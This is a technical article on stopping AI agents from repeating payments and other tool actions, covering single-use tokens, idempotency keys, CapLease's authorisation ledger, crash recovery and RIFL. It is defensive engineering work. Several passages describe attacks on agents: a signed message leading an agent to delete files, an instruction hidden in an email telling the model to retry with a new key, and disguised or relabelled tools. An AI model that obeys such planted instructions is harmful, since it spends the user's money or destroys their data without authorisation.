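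The harm done by a wrong refusal depends on what happens next. IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard for encrypted web connections, lets a returning client send data with its opening message, before the server has answered. An attacker could copy and resend that message, so a server may keep a record of the ones it has seen. *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay* requires servers that use a Bloom filter to reject the early data in an apparent replay without breaking off the connection. The client sends its data again a moment later and loses very little.

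A refused payment has no such fallback. The harness can't distinguish a mistaken refusal from a correct one, so it would have to check whether the money had moved before requesting another token. The filter must also check and set its bits in one atomic step, or the race between A and B returns. When an exact table takes 46 MB, there is little reason to use a filter on a payment server.

### Before or after the transfer

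An atomic insert decides which worker may act. The server's programmers must still decide whether to mark the token before the money moves or afterwards, and a crash between the two steps has opposite results:

| Order | State after the crash | When z1 arrives again |
|---|---|---|
| Mark, then transfer | z1 is marked and no money has moved | The server refuses it, and the bill stays unpaid |
| Transfer, then mark | $500 has moved and z1 looks new | The server accepts it and pays again |

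Marking the token as used after the transfer also reintroduces the race condition, because a second worker can begin a transfer before the first has finished. For payments, marking the token first is normally the better choice. If the transfer then fails, the user can approve the unpaid bill again, whereas recovering a duplicate payment depends on the recipient.

Sometimes the server can avoid the choice. If the accounts are in the same database as the used tokens, one transaction can insert the token and change both balances, and a crash leaves either all of those changes or none of them. More often the transfer goes through another company's system, which can't join the transaction. For that case, Xu and colleagues put a third state between unused and used:

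1. Reserve. The store changes the permission from ISSUED to PREPARED and assigns an idempotency key.
2. Execute. The program sends the call to the tool with that key.
3. Commit. The tool returns a receipt containing the same key. The store checks it and changes the state to COMMITTED.

The key is the hash `H(record identifier || use number || tool)`. Each input is either in the store or fixed in advance, so a program that restarts after a crash computes the same key.

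A crash during step 2 leaves the permission in the PREPARED state. No new request can reserve it, because a request can reserve a permission only from the ISSUED state. If the tool supports idempotency keys, the recovery program can resend the call with the same key. Otherwise, resending isn't safe, but the PREPARED state still shows which transfers someone needs to investigate.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls just before they run, reduces the number of doubtful cases by adding another record. It writes a "dispatch" entry to durable storage before it sends anything. If there is no such entry after a crash, the call never left the machine and the program can safely cancel it. An entry without a receipt means the outcome is unknown, and the program must read the affected resource again before any later step relies on it.

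A permission that has been in PREPARED for a long time should go back to ISSUED only if the bank confirms that it has not made the transfer and won't make it later. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design for agents that make deals between companies, shows why with the example of an airline booking a block of hotel rooms. The airline sets aside the money when it accepts the offer, and the hotel then records exactly one final decision, either a confirmation or a closure that rules out any later confirmation. If the hotel's deadline passes without a reply, the airline still can't treat the offer as closed, because the hotel may have sent a confirmation that is delayed. Similarly, an hour without news from the bank doesn't show that the $500 wasn't transferred.

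### When the store is unavailable

If the tool server can't reach its store, it can either refuse every token (failing closed) or accept tokens without recording them (failing open). Fernandez's protocol requires failing closed. If the software can't write an approval to the ledger, everyone must treat that approval as if it had never existed. But a fault in one database then stops every payment, and an attacker could stop them deliberately by overloading it. Leong accepts the same risk in his prototype but did not measure how much it would disrupt service.

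If the server fails open during an outage, anyone can use any token repeatedly until it expires. The store has no record of those uses, so when it recovers, tokens used during the outage still look unused. To be safe, the server would then have to refuse every token issued before the store recovered, including many valid ones.

A replay cache held only in memory is empty after the server restarts, so the server can't tell which tokens have already been used. With the 60-second tolerance from the earlier example, the server should refuse any token dated before the restart or in the minute after it, which means users will see refusals for about a minute. A store restored from an old backup is also missing records, and the missing period can be much longer. Failing open, or accepting tokens the server can't check, is reasonable for a tool that reads the weather but not for one that moves money.

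### Revocation

Suppose the user presses "cancel" just as the harness sends the transfer. If the server keeps cancelled tokens in a separate list, a worker can check the list, find nothing, and reserve z1 just after the cancellation arrives. This is the race between A and B again, and the same technique fixes it:

```sql
UPDATE tokens SET state = 'REVOKED'
WHERE token_id = :token_id AND state = 'ISSUED';
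```

The cancellation and the reservation each require the row to be in the ISSUED state, so only one of them can succeed. If the cancellation comes first, the transfer can't begin. If the reservation comes first, the cancellation changes no rows, and the bank's app should tell the user that the payment is already under way. CapLease follows this rule, and Xu and colleagues included 50 deliberate races between revocation and use in their tests.

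An administrator may also withdraw a whole class of permissions while a call is running. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, the program making the call first takes a temporary lock on the current policy. If the policy has already changed, the program cancels the call. Otherwise, the administrator's change waits until the call has finished.

Revoking an issuer's signing key takes longer, because every server that trusts the key has to be notified. Fernandez points out that a server will keep accepting tokens that a thief signs with the key until it receives the revocation, and that revocation can't undo completed actions.

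### When an attacker spends the token first

Even a perfect record of used tokens cannot stop a thief who presents a stolen token before the harness does. To defend against this, the server must check that the requester holds the token's key (proof of possession) before marking the token as used. Recording the key that came with each request also helps. The harness gets the same refusal whether a thief or its own earlier request used the token, and the recorded key may be the only way to tell which happened.

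Proof of possession does not help if the attacker can influence the rightful holder. Leong gave the software running an agent a valid single-use token for deleting files in one folder, then sent the agent a correctly signed message asking it to delete files there. The agent did so in 31 of 42 trials. The single-use limit would stop the attacker from using the token for a second deletion, but the first may be all the attacker needs.

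### Evidence from tests and proofs

Leong also tested replay directly. Each token contained a hash of the arguments and a nonce, a random value meant for one use. After the model used a token, Leong immediately presented it to the same issuer again. The software refused all 452 replayed tokens.

This shows that the check worked in the conditions tested, but the check is deterministic, so a hundred repetitions add little evidence to the first few. All the attempts also took place within one running process, with no restart. Leong tested simultaneous presentations only on the component that checks tokens. He did not test for races between the check and the action in the complete system, where the race between A and B would occur.

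A replay test can easily mislead, as an earlier version of Leong's evaluation shows. It reported that the software had rejected all 300 replayed records. When Leong checked the logs, he found that the software had rejected them for having invalid authentication codes, so the test had never exercised the replay checks. In the later version, the software rejected 150 records for being too old and 150 for carrying a used nonce, as he had intended.

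Li and colleagues offer a proof instead of a test. In their protocol, a verifier approves a call and issues a one-shot token:

`token = MAC( attempt || sequence number || state version || policy version || H(call) || H(restrictions) )`

MAC is a message authentication code, and the restrictions are any changes the system makes to the call before it runs. The verifier approves each attempt at most once. The executor, which makes the call, then uses a compare-and-swap to record that it has used the token for that attempt. Both steps are necessary because someone could present the token again while the first call was still running. The paper proves that the executor admits each token at most once, even across a restart.

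The proof assumes that nobody can forge the authentication code, attempt identifiers never repeat, each operation on the store happens as if at one instant, records survive crashes, and nobody can return the store to an earlier state. The last assumption is hard to guarantee for a system that keeps backups. The protocol also allows only one call at a time, so a slow tool would hold up all the others. Li and colleagues describe it as extra protection for distributed deployments and did not include it in the software they evaluated. They also note that it limits how often a token is accepted but does not limit how often money moves.

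The Agent Control Protocol's capability tokens contain a nonce, but the server does not keep a list of nonces it has seen. It relies instead on expiry dates and the agent's recent history. Each request gets a risk score. The software approves requests that score below 40, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person for review, and denies any that score higher. Three identical requests within five minutes add 15 points to the score, and three denials within ten minutes temporarily block the agent.

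Fernandez tested this with a payment request that started at 55 points:

| Test | Requests | Sent for review | Denied | Blocked after denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary varied requests | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same request, one after another | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Same request from five workers at once | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Account name changed slightly each time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

No repeated payment went through automatically, but a score of 55 would have sent even a first, legitimate request for review. In another of his experiments, which is more relevant to the $500 example, an agent made 500 identical transfer requests, each with a starting score of 35, low enough for automatic approval. The software approved 2, sent 8 for review, denied 3 and blocked 487. A version that ignored history approved all 500. Using history was a large improvement, but a user who had authorized only one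 transfer would still have paid twice. All 500 requests also carried the same timestamp. Under the protocol's scoring rules, an agent that waited three minutes between repeats would never make three in five minutes, so the software would keep approving them for as long as the token was valid.

A record of past requests can also count against legitimate new ones. In an earlier version of the scoring rules, eleven harmless reads raised the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, so the software denied it instead of sending it for review. Fernandez corrected this by counting requests separately for each operation and resource.

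The history check has one advantage over a list of used identifiers, which could miss repeated requests that have new signatures. Each repeat in the replay test had a new signature, much like a repeat made with a fresh token for an old approval. The protocol also specifies a separate execution token, which the software issues after approving a request and the receiving system must refuse the second time. The replay experiments tested the risk scores, not this token.

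## Limiting the authorisation instead of the token

Even with a perfect record of used tokens, the $500 transfer could happen twice, because the issuer can create a new token, z2, after z1 is used. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, which means using one authorisation more often than the user allowed. It can happen even when each token is used only once. They propose recording the user's decision and counting every use against that record, however many tokens the issuer creates.

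### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues tested 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, outgoing messages and deletions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. Models from three families attempted every combination three times, which gave 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs (39.8 per cent). The rate was 58 per cent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous result, and 24 per cent after a restart or a hand-over to another agent. It varied little between model families, from 36 to 44 per cent. An issuer that tracked only tokens refused the old token every time but created a new one for all 4,036 requests.

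Agents that check before retrying do much better. Li found that the most capable models, when told to do everything exactly once, duplicated only 0.5 per cent of writes after a lost acknowledgement. But a bank can't assume that every agent is so careful.

A later version of AP2, Google's payment protocol, still has this problem. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs an open mandate, which limits what the agent may buy. The agent then uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for a particular checkout. One decision by the user can therefore support many closed mandates, each of which looks new. The specification forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. If the reply is lost, an agent that follows the rule stops, because it never receives a rejection. However, the specification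 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore the rule.

The companies that check mandates can enforce a limit, but only if they keep a record of earlier purchases. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists among AP2's security requirements that each closed mandate works only once and that an open mandate supports several purchases only while their total stays within its limits. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, ran AP2's reference code and found that two payments, each within the budget, both passed unless the company using the code kept its own running total.

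In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay had already proposed a partial fix for AP2. They give each mandate a random value that the verifier accepts only once. In simulation, the verifier blocked every replayed mandate. A new mandate would carry a new value, though, so the verifier would accept it.

### What CapLease records

CapLease comes into play after another program, the authority gate, has decided that an action is permissible. It starts by working out an identity for the action that doesn't depend on any token:

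`action identity = (user, hash of operation, hash of all arguments, target resource)`

For the $500 transfer, this covers who is paying, the transfer operation, the amount and payee, and the account that the money leaves. CapLease combines the action identity with the confirmation event and the number of permitted uses, *b*:

`authorisation = (action identity, confirmation event, b)`

The authorisation record stores these three items, a permanent record identifier, a start time and an expiry time. It also stores the context in which the permission is valid: the program that may use it, the session and task, and the versions of the policy and the tool's description. The action identity deliberately excludes this context, because otherwise restarting the agent in a new session would produce a new identity, and the issuer could authorise another $500.

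When a request arrives, the issuer recomputes the action identity from the full arguments and checks that the user's confirmation covers that action and that number of uses. It then looks for a record with the same action identity and confirmation event, and returns it if it exists or creates one if it doesn't. The issuer does all of this in a single database transaction, and a uniqueness rule like the one for used tokens stops two simultaneous requests from each creating a record.

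The issuer gives the harness a manifest, which is a copy of the record with an authentication code. The manifest is CapLease's capability token. Copying it does no harm, because every copy refers to the same record.

### The transfer, with a crash

Each permitted use is a slot in the record, and each slot goes through the three states described earlier: Issued, Prepared and Committed. Suppose the program that makes the call, the executor, crashes at the worst moment:

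1. The user approves the transfer. The issuer creates record R with one slot, in the Issued state.
2. The executor presents the manifest. The ledger, which is the database of records, changes the slot to Prepared in one atomic step and computes the idempotency key `k = H(R || 1 || transfer)`, where 1 is the slot number.
3. The executor sends the transfer to the bank with k, and the bank moves $500.
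4. The executor crashes before the bank's receipt arrives.
5. The model learns only that something failed, and asks for the transfer again. The issuer finds record R and returns it. The only slot is already in the Prepared state, so the request can't start a second transfer.
6. The executor restarts, finds the Prepared slot, computes the same k and sends the transfer again.
7. The bank recognises k and returns the first receipt without moving any money.
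8. The ledger checks that the receipt contains k and changes the slot to Committed.

The executor can use the same recovery procedure without determining when it crashed. If it had stopped just before step 3, the bank would receive k for the first time in step 6 and make the payment then. The user pays $500 in both cases.

As before, the user can cancel the transfer only until the slot reaches Prepared.

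### Sharing an authorisation

When an agent hands the transfer to a helper that specialises in payments, CapLease creates a child context under the same authorisation record. The child can have a shorter expiry time or a narrower scope than the parent, but it can't have a different action or confirmation event. Creating the child reserves or uses up part of the parent's allowance, so if only one use is permitted, either the agent or its helper can make the transfer, but not both.

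Schrock (2026) proposes a similar rule in an individual Internet-Draft, *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*. A parent that delegates $100 must first record $100 of its own budget as spent, and all participants must use the same store. *ToolFence* (2026), a system that checks agents' calls against a plan, also counts free uses separately from those reserved by a call in progress.

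If *b* is 5, CapLease creates five slots. Each has its own key because the slot number goes into the hash, so the bank can tell the fourth payment from a retry of the third. Schrock's budgets can instead be sums of money. Such a budget allows repetition up to its limit. With $2,500 available, an agent that retries a $500 payment under a new operation number can pay twice.

The choice between counting uses and counting money can matter even when both limits allow everything the user wants. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, with an alternative recipient for each, and allows at most one payout to be switched to its alternative. If the company decides to switch the largest payout, a cap on the total amount switched must be at least 12 units to allow it. Under that cap, a hijacked agent could send the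 12 units to the original recipient and switch the three smaller payouts, so that all 24 units went to the wrong people. With a limit of one switch, the worst loss is 12 + 4 = 16 units. In larger batches built from simulated payment data, counting switches reduced the worst loss by about 3 to 17 per cent.

### The guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove that, for every authorisation:

`effects caused ≤ calls admitted ≤ uses issued ≤ b`

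The proof works from right to left. The ledger allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation event, with at most *b* slots, so the issuer can issue at most *b* uses. A slot can move from Issued to Prepared only once, so each slot admits at most one call. Every retry from a slot carries the same key, so a tool server that honours keys causes at most one effect for each admitted call.

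Each step depends on assumptions, and each assumption can fail in a recognisable way:

| Assumption | What can happen to the $500 if it fails |
|---|---|
| Equivalent calls get the same action identity, and different actions get different ones | The system treats a repeated transfer as new, or a transfer to someone else as approved |
| Descriptions of tools and records of where data came from are correct | The gate permits a transfer that the user never wanted |
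| One user decision always has the same identifier | One click creates two records, and the user pays $1,000 |
| The ledger handles each operation as if at one instant, keeps it after a crash, and never returns to an older state | A spent slot becomes usable again |
| Nobody can impersonate an authorised program or forge a manifest | A thief's program uses the permission |
| The tool server performs each key at most once | The retry in step 6 moves another $500 |

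The last assumption is the hardest to meet because the tool server often belongs to another company. When Xu and colleagues removed it, a crash after the effect but before the receipt caused duplicate effects, even though the ledger had admitted only one call.

The third assumption is easier to satisfy. The approval page can create the confirmation identifier when it displays the prompt, so a double click or a re-sent web request carries the same identifier.

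The guarantee also covers only calls that go through CapLease, and because it is an upper limit, it does not ensure that any bill is paid.

### Tests against other controls

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other controls on 282 workflows. Each workflow contained an unauthorised action, a change to the arguments, a request for a fresh token, and an attempt to use the same token twice. Three of the other systems mainly check whether an action is permissible: Progent applies programmable rules, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority just before the call. SUDP, described earlier, ties a single-use approval to one operation. The figures show how often each kind of failure got through:

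| Control | Unauthorised action | Changed arguments | Fresh token | Same token twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease without an authority gate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

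Progent, PACT and AIRGuard score 100 per cent in the last two columns because they don't count uses. They would allow a second $500 transfer to the electricity company for the same reasons as the first. Used alone, CapLease would block the second transfer, but it would still let an unauthorised transfer execute once.

The figure for fresh tokens is probably unfair to SUDP, because the test gave repeated requests new approvals based on the user's original confirmation. As designed, SUDP requires a new passkey signature for each approval, so the user would at least see a second prompt.

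Xu and colleagues also stopped and restarted processes in 12,000 different schedules, covering twelve possible crash points. No spent permission became usable again, no call exceeded its limit, and, as long as the tool server honoured keys, no effect happened twice. A further 7,896 tests with limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 uses found no violation. All 1,128 legitimate configurations could use their full allowance, so CapLease did not achieve these results by refusing everything.

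Issuing, preparing and committing one use took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95 per cent of operations finished within 1.41 milliseconds. With eight workers, the system handled 4,650 operations a second. The prototype used a single transactional SQL database, and the tests used SQLite, which normally keeps its data in a file on one machine. The timings therefore probably exclude the network delay that a shared ledger would add.

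The crash tests also omitted the hardest failures. They killed processes but didn't cut the power, which can destroy data that the operating system hasn't yet written to disk. They used a single database, so there was no second copy of the ledger that could fall behind or take over with recent records missing. They also didn't restore an old backup, because the guarantee assumes that nobody does.

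### Why an ordinary ledger did equally well

Xu and colleagues also built a version without a manifest, called Server Ledger. It keeps the same records and follows the same transitions, but the executor receives only a protected reference to the record and has the server check each step. Like CapLease, it had no failures in any category of replay test. The tests included 28,200 races between cancellation and use across the two designs.

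This result was almost inevitable, because the two designs share their database logic and differ only in what the executor carries. It still shows that the protection comes from the ledger. Schrock reaches the same conclusion in his draft: "The signed object without the state machine is replayable budget metadata."

The executor can read the permitted amount and payee from a manifest, reject a mismatched call immediately, and show an auditor what the issuer approved. This helps when different teams or companies run the issuer and the executor. But the executor still has to contact the ledger before every use. A company that runs both parts could use a plain database with a reference number and lose no protection against repeated payments.

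### When two calls are the same action

The ledger can detect a repeated request only if both requests produce the same action identity, but a model may express the same request differently each time. One call might give the amount as 500 dollars and the next as 50,000 cents, or one might name the electricity company and the next give its account number. Putting the fields in a standard order doesn't remove either difference. The software needs rules for each tool that convert equivalent arguments into one form, a process called canonicalisation.

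*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) is a system that authorises agents' actions. In one example, three calls send the same email, but the second lists its fields in a different order, and the third has an extra empty field and a space after the message. Faramesh gives all three the same hash. Ignoring the space is sensible in an email but could be wrong in a password, so one set of rules can't serve every tool.

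Kodathala and colleagues' approval gateway resolves shortcuts in file paths, converts email addresses to lower case, and reduces web addresses to their main parts. It rejects any argument that the tool's description doesn't list. Taken literally, the rule for web addresses would treat two addresses as the same if they differ only after the question mark, where some sites put an order number.

Xu and colleagues tested canonicalisation on 648 pairs of calls to 27 high-risk tools. The two calls had the same effect in half the pairs and different effects in the other half. With rules for each tool, the share of equivalent pairs that went unrecognised fell from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent, or from about 45 pairs to 3. The rules never treated calls with different effects as equivalent, but with 324 such pairs, the true rate of this error could still be up to about 1 per cent, which would be high for a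 bank.

If the system fails to recognise that two calls are equivalent, it gives the second a new action identity, which the user's confirmation doesn't cover. CapLease should then refuse the call or ask the user again. A user who thinks the first payment failed might approve the second, and CapLease would treat the approval as a new decision and allow another $500. A prompt that showed the earlier payment and its status would help the user avoid paying twice.

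If the system treats two different actions as the same, an attacker may be able to use the approval for one to carry out the other. Designers therefore prefer to refuse doubtful cases. CapLease rejects ambiguous calls, and Schrock's draft requires a refusal whenever the software can't determine whether an action falls within the permission.

### Two payments of $50

Sometimes the user really does want the same thing twice. Suppose they owe Sam $50 for dinner and another $50 for concert tickets. Both payments have the same payer, payee, amount and account, so they have the same action identity. They differ from one repeated payment only in what the user decided, and the treatment depends on what the system counts:

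| Situation | Counts tokens | Counts actions | Counts actions and confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $50 approval, requested again after a lost reply | Pays $100 | Pays $50 | Pays $50 |
| Two separate $50 approvals | Pays $100 | Pays $50 | Pays $100 |

Only the last column gives the right result in both situations. Faramesh recognises duplicates by the hash of the action alone. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 workers, Faramesh never executed the action twice. But the same rule would apparently treat the payment for the tickets as a duplicate of the payment for dinner.

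CapLease can represent Sam's payments as two confirmations with one use each or as one confirmation with two uses. Zheng and colleagues give each payment in a batch its own identity "even when transfer details coincide", and every copy of one authorisation keeps that identity.

A payment reference such as "dinner" or "tickets" would also separate the two, since it is one of the arguments, but it would be a poor substitute for the confirmation event. If the model wrote "dinner" the first time and "dinner on Friday" when retrying, one payment would look like two.

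The harness must also attach the right confirmation to each request. If it confuses the two payments to Sam, the total still can't exceed $100, but an attempt to cancel one payment could cancel the other. If it asks for a new confirmation every time a call fails, it relies entirely on the user to notice whether the request is a retry or a new payment.

### Wrong labels

CapLease relies on other software to identify dangerous tools. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when that information is wrong, using 9,584 security cases. With correct labels, no unsafe action got through. When they marked tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 cases (97.1 per cent) ended in an unsafe action. When they marked text from outside sources as if it came from the user, the figure was 94.1 per cent. When they left out the organisation's own policy, it was only 1.5 per cent.

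Signing the labels prevents someone from changing them later. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues used 74 tool descriptions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. They hid each of the 27 high-risk tools inside a generic wrapper, and separately changed its label to make it look harmless. Systems that classified tools by name or description accepted all 27 wrapped tools, and a system that relied on unsigned labels accepted all 27 with altered labels. Signed labels stopped both attacks without blocking any of the 47 wrapped harmless tools. But a signature can't correct a developer's mistake. If the bank signs a description that calls its transfer tool read-only, every later check will rely on that error.

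### Refusals that give reasons

A refusal protects the money but can leave the agent stuck. If the ledger returns only "denied", the agent can't tell a spent permission from a temporary fault and may try again. Xu and colleagues compared kinds of refusal on 100 tasks in which the agent was under attack. Agents safely completed 9 tasks without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the reasons for refusal to make a new plan.

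Other experiments found smaller gains. *MetaPermit* (2026), which presents a system that controls agents' access to tools, tested one model on 70 attacks that triggered refusals. The agent finished the user's task in 50 per cent of cases after a refusal with specific reasons, compared with 32.5 per cent after a generic message. Specific reasons also reduced repeated refusals from 70 to 56 per cent of cases. No attack succeeded with either kind of message.

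*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks each call against formal rules. Returning the broken rule and a hint raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48, and four of the five models completed more tasks than after a bare refusal. The largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9 to 71.2 per cent.

For the $500 transfer, the ledger already has the most useful reason to give the agent, and giving it does not authorise a second payment. If the slot is Committed, the reply can include the bank's receipt, and the agent can tell the user that the bill is paid. If the slot is Prepared, the reply can include a notice that recovery is under way and an instruction to wait.

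Sankar and colleagues go further and have software search for a similar call that the rules would allow. In one example, it reduces a purchase from 70 units to 40 to fit the remaining budget. The search found an acceptable change for 88 of 252 refusals caused by argument values, usually within a few milliseconds. The system doesn't yet use this search while agents are running. Such a change suits a flexible shopping budget, but a transfer of $400 instead of $500 would be a different action that the user would have to confirm separately.

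## Idempotency keys at the tool

CapLease could safely re-send the $500 transfer after a crash only because the bank recognised the idempotency key and returned the original receipt. Many payment companies and cloud providers accept such keys, but they differ in how long they remember a key and in what they return when a caller uses it again.

### What the server does with a key

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* covers API v1, the interface most software uses to connect to the payment company. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Transactions* gives similar rules for one of Amazon's cloud databases, where the key is called a client token. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose a common standard for web services in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*. An IETF working group has adopted their draft, so it is further along than the individual drafts on tokens, but it is not yet a standard. The current version,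 08, is dated 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027.

| Request | Stripe (API v1) | AWS (DynamoDB) | Jena and colleagues (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key | Runs it and saves the response | Runs it | Run it |
| Same key, first request finished | Returns the saved response, even if it was an error | Reports success and changes nothing | Reply in a way consistent with the request having been completed |
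| Same key, first request still running | Error 409 | Error | Error 409 |
| Same key, different arguments | Error | Error | Error 422 |
| Same key after it has expired | Runs it as new, at some point after 24 hours | Runs it as new after 10 minutes | The server sets a time limit and publishes it |

The draft leaves the second row vague on purpose. Version 08 introduced that wording, and the working group is still discussing it. The disagreement matters most when the first request ended in a server error (HTTP 500). Stripe's *Advanced error handling* requires developers to treat the outcome as unknown, because the payment may have gone through anyway. API v1 returns the same saved error to every retry, even if Stripe has since repaired the payment. A harness that retries until it succeeds will keep getting that error, and one that switches to a new key may pay twice, so the harness has to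 look up the payment instead. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a more helpful rule for the company's newer services, where a retry runs the failed work again and returns an up-to-date response. Keys for these services last for 30 days.

A 409 error is also easy to misread. It means the first request is still running, so the harness should wait and retry with the same key. If it treats the error as a failure and creates a new key, it can start a second payment. DynamoDB returns a similar error, but Botocore's *TransactionInProgressException* suggests that a retry can help finish the transaction already under way, and recommends allowing time for a retry at least five seconds after the first attempt.

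Comparing a request's arguments with those first sent under the same key catches keys that callers reuse by mistake. Stripe added this check in 2015. Before then, according to Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015), callers got an error only if they reused a key for a different kind of request, so a changed amount produced no warning. A server can make the comparison by storing a hash of the original arguments. AdCP, a protocol for advertising agents, removes certain fields and puts the rest into standard form before hashing.

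An agent can fail this check by rewording its request when it retries. If the model changes the payment note from "electricity" to "electricity bill", the server will refuse the retry. The refusal is safe, but the harness still has no receipt. The harness should therefore save the whole request with the key and re-send that saved copy, whatever the model writes the second time.

The last row of the table is the most dangerous, because a retry with an expired key makes a new payment. Liquibase's *DynamoDB transaction retry behavior* describes how Liquibase, a tool for updating databases, can make a change in DynamoDB and then fail to record that it did so. If someone retries within ten minutes, DynamoDB recognises the token and doesn't repeat the change. After ten minutes, a retry attempts the change again. Adding a row then fails because the row already exists, but an instruction to add $500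 to a balance would add the money twice. Agents often wait longer than ten minutes for a person to answer a question, and an agent that stops on Friday and restarts on Monday has also passed Stripe's 24-hour limit. After that limit, Stripe tells developers not to retry with either the old key or a new one until they have found out what happened.

Keys can also be limited by place. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* explains that when a customer rents a virtual server, a client token prevents duplicates only within one region, or within one zone of a region. If a harness loses contact with one region and retries in another with the same token, the customer can end up with two servers.

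### Saving the key together with the effect

A server can follow all these rules and still pay twice if it saves the key separately from the payment. Suppose the bank keeps its keys in a fast cache and its accounts in a database:

1. The harness sends the transfer with key k.
2. The server looks for k in the cache and finds nothing.
3. The server moves $500, and the database commits the change.
4. The server crashes before it writes k to the cache.
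5. The harness sends the transfer again with k, as it should.
6. The server finds nothing in the cache and moves another $500.

Saving k first can leave the bill unpaid after a crash, just as marking a token first can. The server needs to do both in one database transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO requests (caller, key, args_hash, response)
  VALUES (:caller, :k, :args_hash, :receipt);
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 500 WHERE id = :payer;
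UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance + 500 WHERE id = :payee;
COMMIT;
```

The table allows only one row for each combination of caller and key. If the server crashes before the last line, the database undoes everything, including the record of k, so the retry starts from the beginning. If the server crashes after that line, the money has already moved and the receipt is saved. When two copies of the request arrive together, the second insert waits for the first transaction and then fails, and the server returns the stored receipt.

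Engineers agree on this rule but don't always apply it. Prerit Munjal included it in slides for a 2026 conference on the Model Context Protocol, yet the code sample on the same slide checks the key, makes a refund and stores the key in three separate steps. The sample is only a sketch, but anyone who copied it would get the duplicate above. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* tells developers to cover both the key and the change with a lock or a transaction, but it also lists a separate cache among the places to keep keys, even though a transaction in the bank's database can't include a write to that cache.

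The single transaction works when the whole effect is in one database, which *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* treats as the simple case. If a payment has to go through another bank, rolling back the local database won't return the money. AWS advises passing the key to every downstream service, each of which must recognise it. A single service that ignores keys can still cause a duplicate.

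### RIFL and the deletion of old records

No server can keep every key forever. Lee, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, worked out when it is safe to delete one. Their system, RIFL, makes remote calls linearizable, meaning each call appears to happen exactly once, at a single instant between the request and the reply. They built it into RAMCloud, an in-memory storage system.

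They wanted this guarantee even for operations that look safe to repeat. Suppose an agent sets the user's daily spending limit to $500 and the reply gets lost. The user then lowers the limit to $200, and the agent's retry raises it back to $500. Setting the limit twice is harmless only if nobody changes it in between.

Every RIFL call has an identifier that combines a 64-bit client number with a 64-bit sequence number, and a retry carries the same identifier. When the server finishes the call, it saves the identifier and result in a completion record, in the same atomic step as the change the call makes. If the data later moves to another machine, the record moves with it, so the new machine can still look it up when a retry arrives.

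Every call includes the lowest sequence number for which the client has not yet received a reply, so that the server can delete records the client no longer needs. If that number is 40, the server can delete the client's records for calls 1 to 39, because the client has those results and will never retry those calls. One slow call can delay the deletion of many later records, so RIFL stops a client from starting new calls once 512 records are held up this way. If a late copy of call 39 then arrives, the server returns an error because 39 is below 40.

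A client that crashes never confirms anything, so its records would pile up. Stripe and AWS delete such records after a fixed time. Lee and colleagues rejected this approach because a client cut off for longer than that could reconnect, retry a finished call and run it twice without anyone noticing. In RIFL, each client instead holds a lease that it must keep renewing, and its identifier is valid only while the lease lasts. When the lease expires, the server deletes the client's records and refuses its calls. The client may never learn whether its last call went through, but it learns that there is a problem, and no payment is made twice.

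This protection adds little delay. RIFL added 530 nanoseconds to a write that took 13.5 microseconds, or about 4 per cent. But Lee and colleagues controlled all the clients, and a public payment service would find it hard to manage a lease for every customer's software. The service could get some of the benefit by requiring each key to contain its creation time and refusing any key older than its oldest record. Jena and colleagues allow servers to require time-based keys, though only to help with deletion.

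RIFL's guarantee also depends on the client keeping a record of its calls. A harness that keeps its identifiers only in memory loses them in a crash, so it must save each one to disk before sending the request. Even then, the last client in the chain is a person, and Lee and colleagues observe that people don't attach identifiers to their requests. If a browser crashes during an order, the customer has to look through the order history before trying again.

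### Who chooses the key

An idempotency key must stay the same for every retry of one operation and change when the user requests a new operation. The model is a poor choice for managing the key because, if it writes the key as an argument, it has to copy a long random string exactly on each retry and generate a new one when the user asks for another payment. An attacker could also hide an instruction in an email telling the model to pick a new key and try again.

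The harness is a better choice, but the same problem can occur there. Stripe's libraries can create a key automatically and reuse it for their own retries. Suppose the library sends the $500 transfer with key k1, retries twice and gives up. The model then proposes the transfer again, the harness calls the library a second time, and the library creates a new key, k2. Stripe has no record of k2, so it pays another $500, although both keys worked as intended. For retries that span separate calls or a restart, Stripe tells developers to create and save the key themselves.

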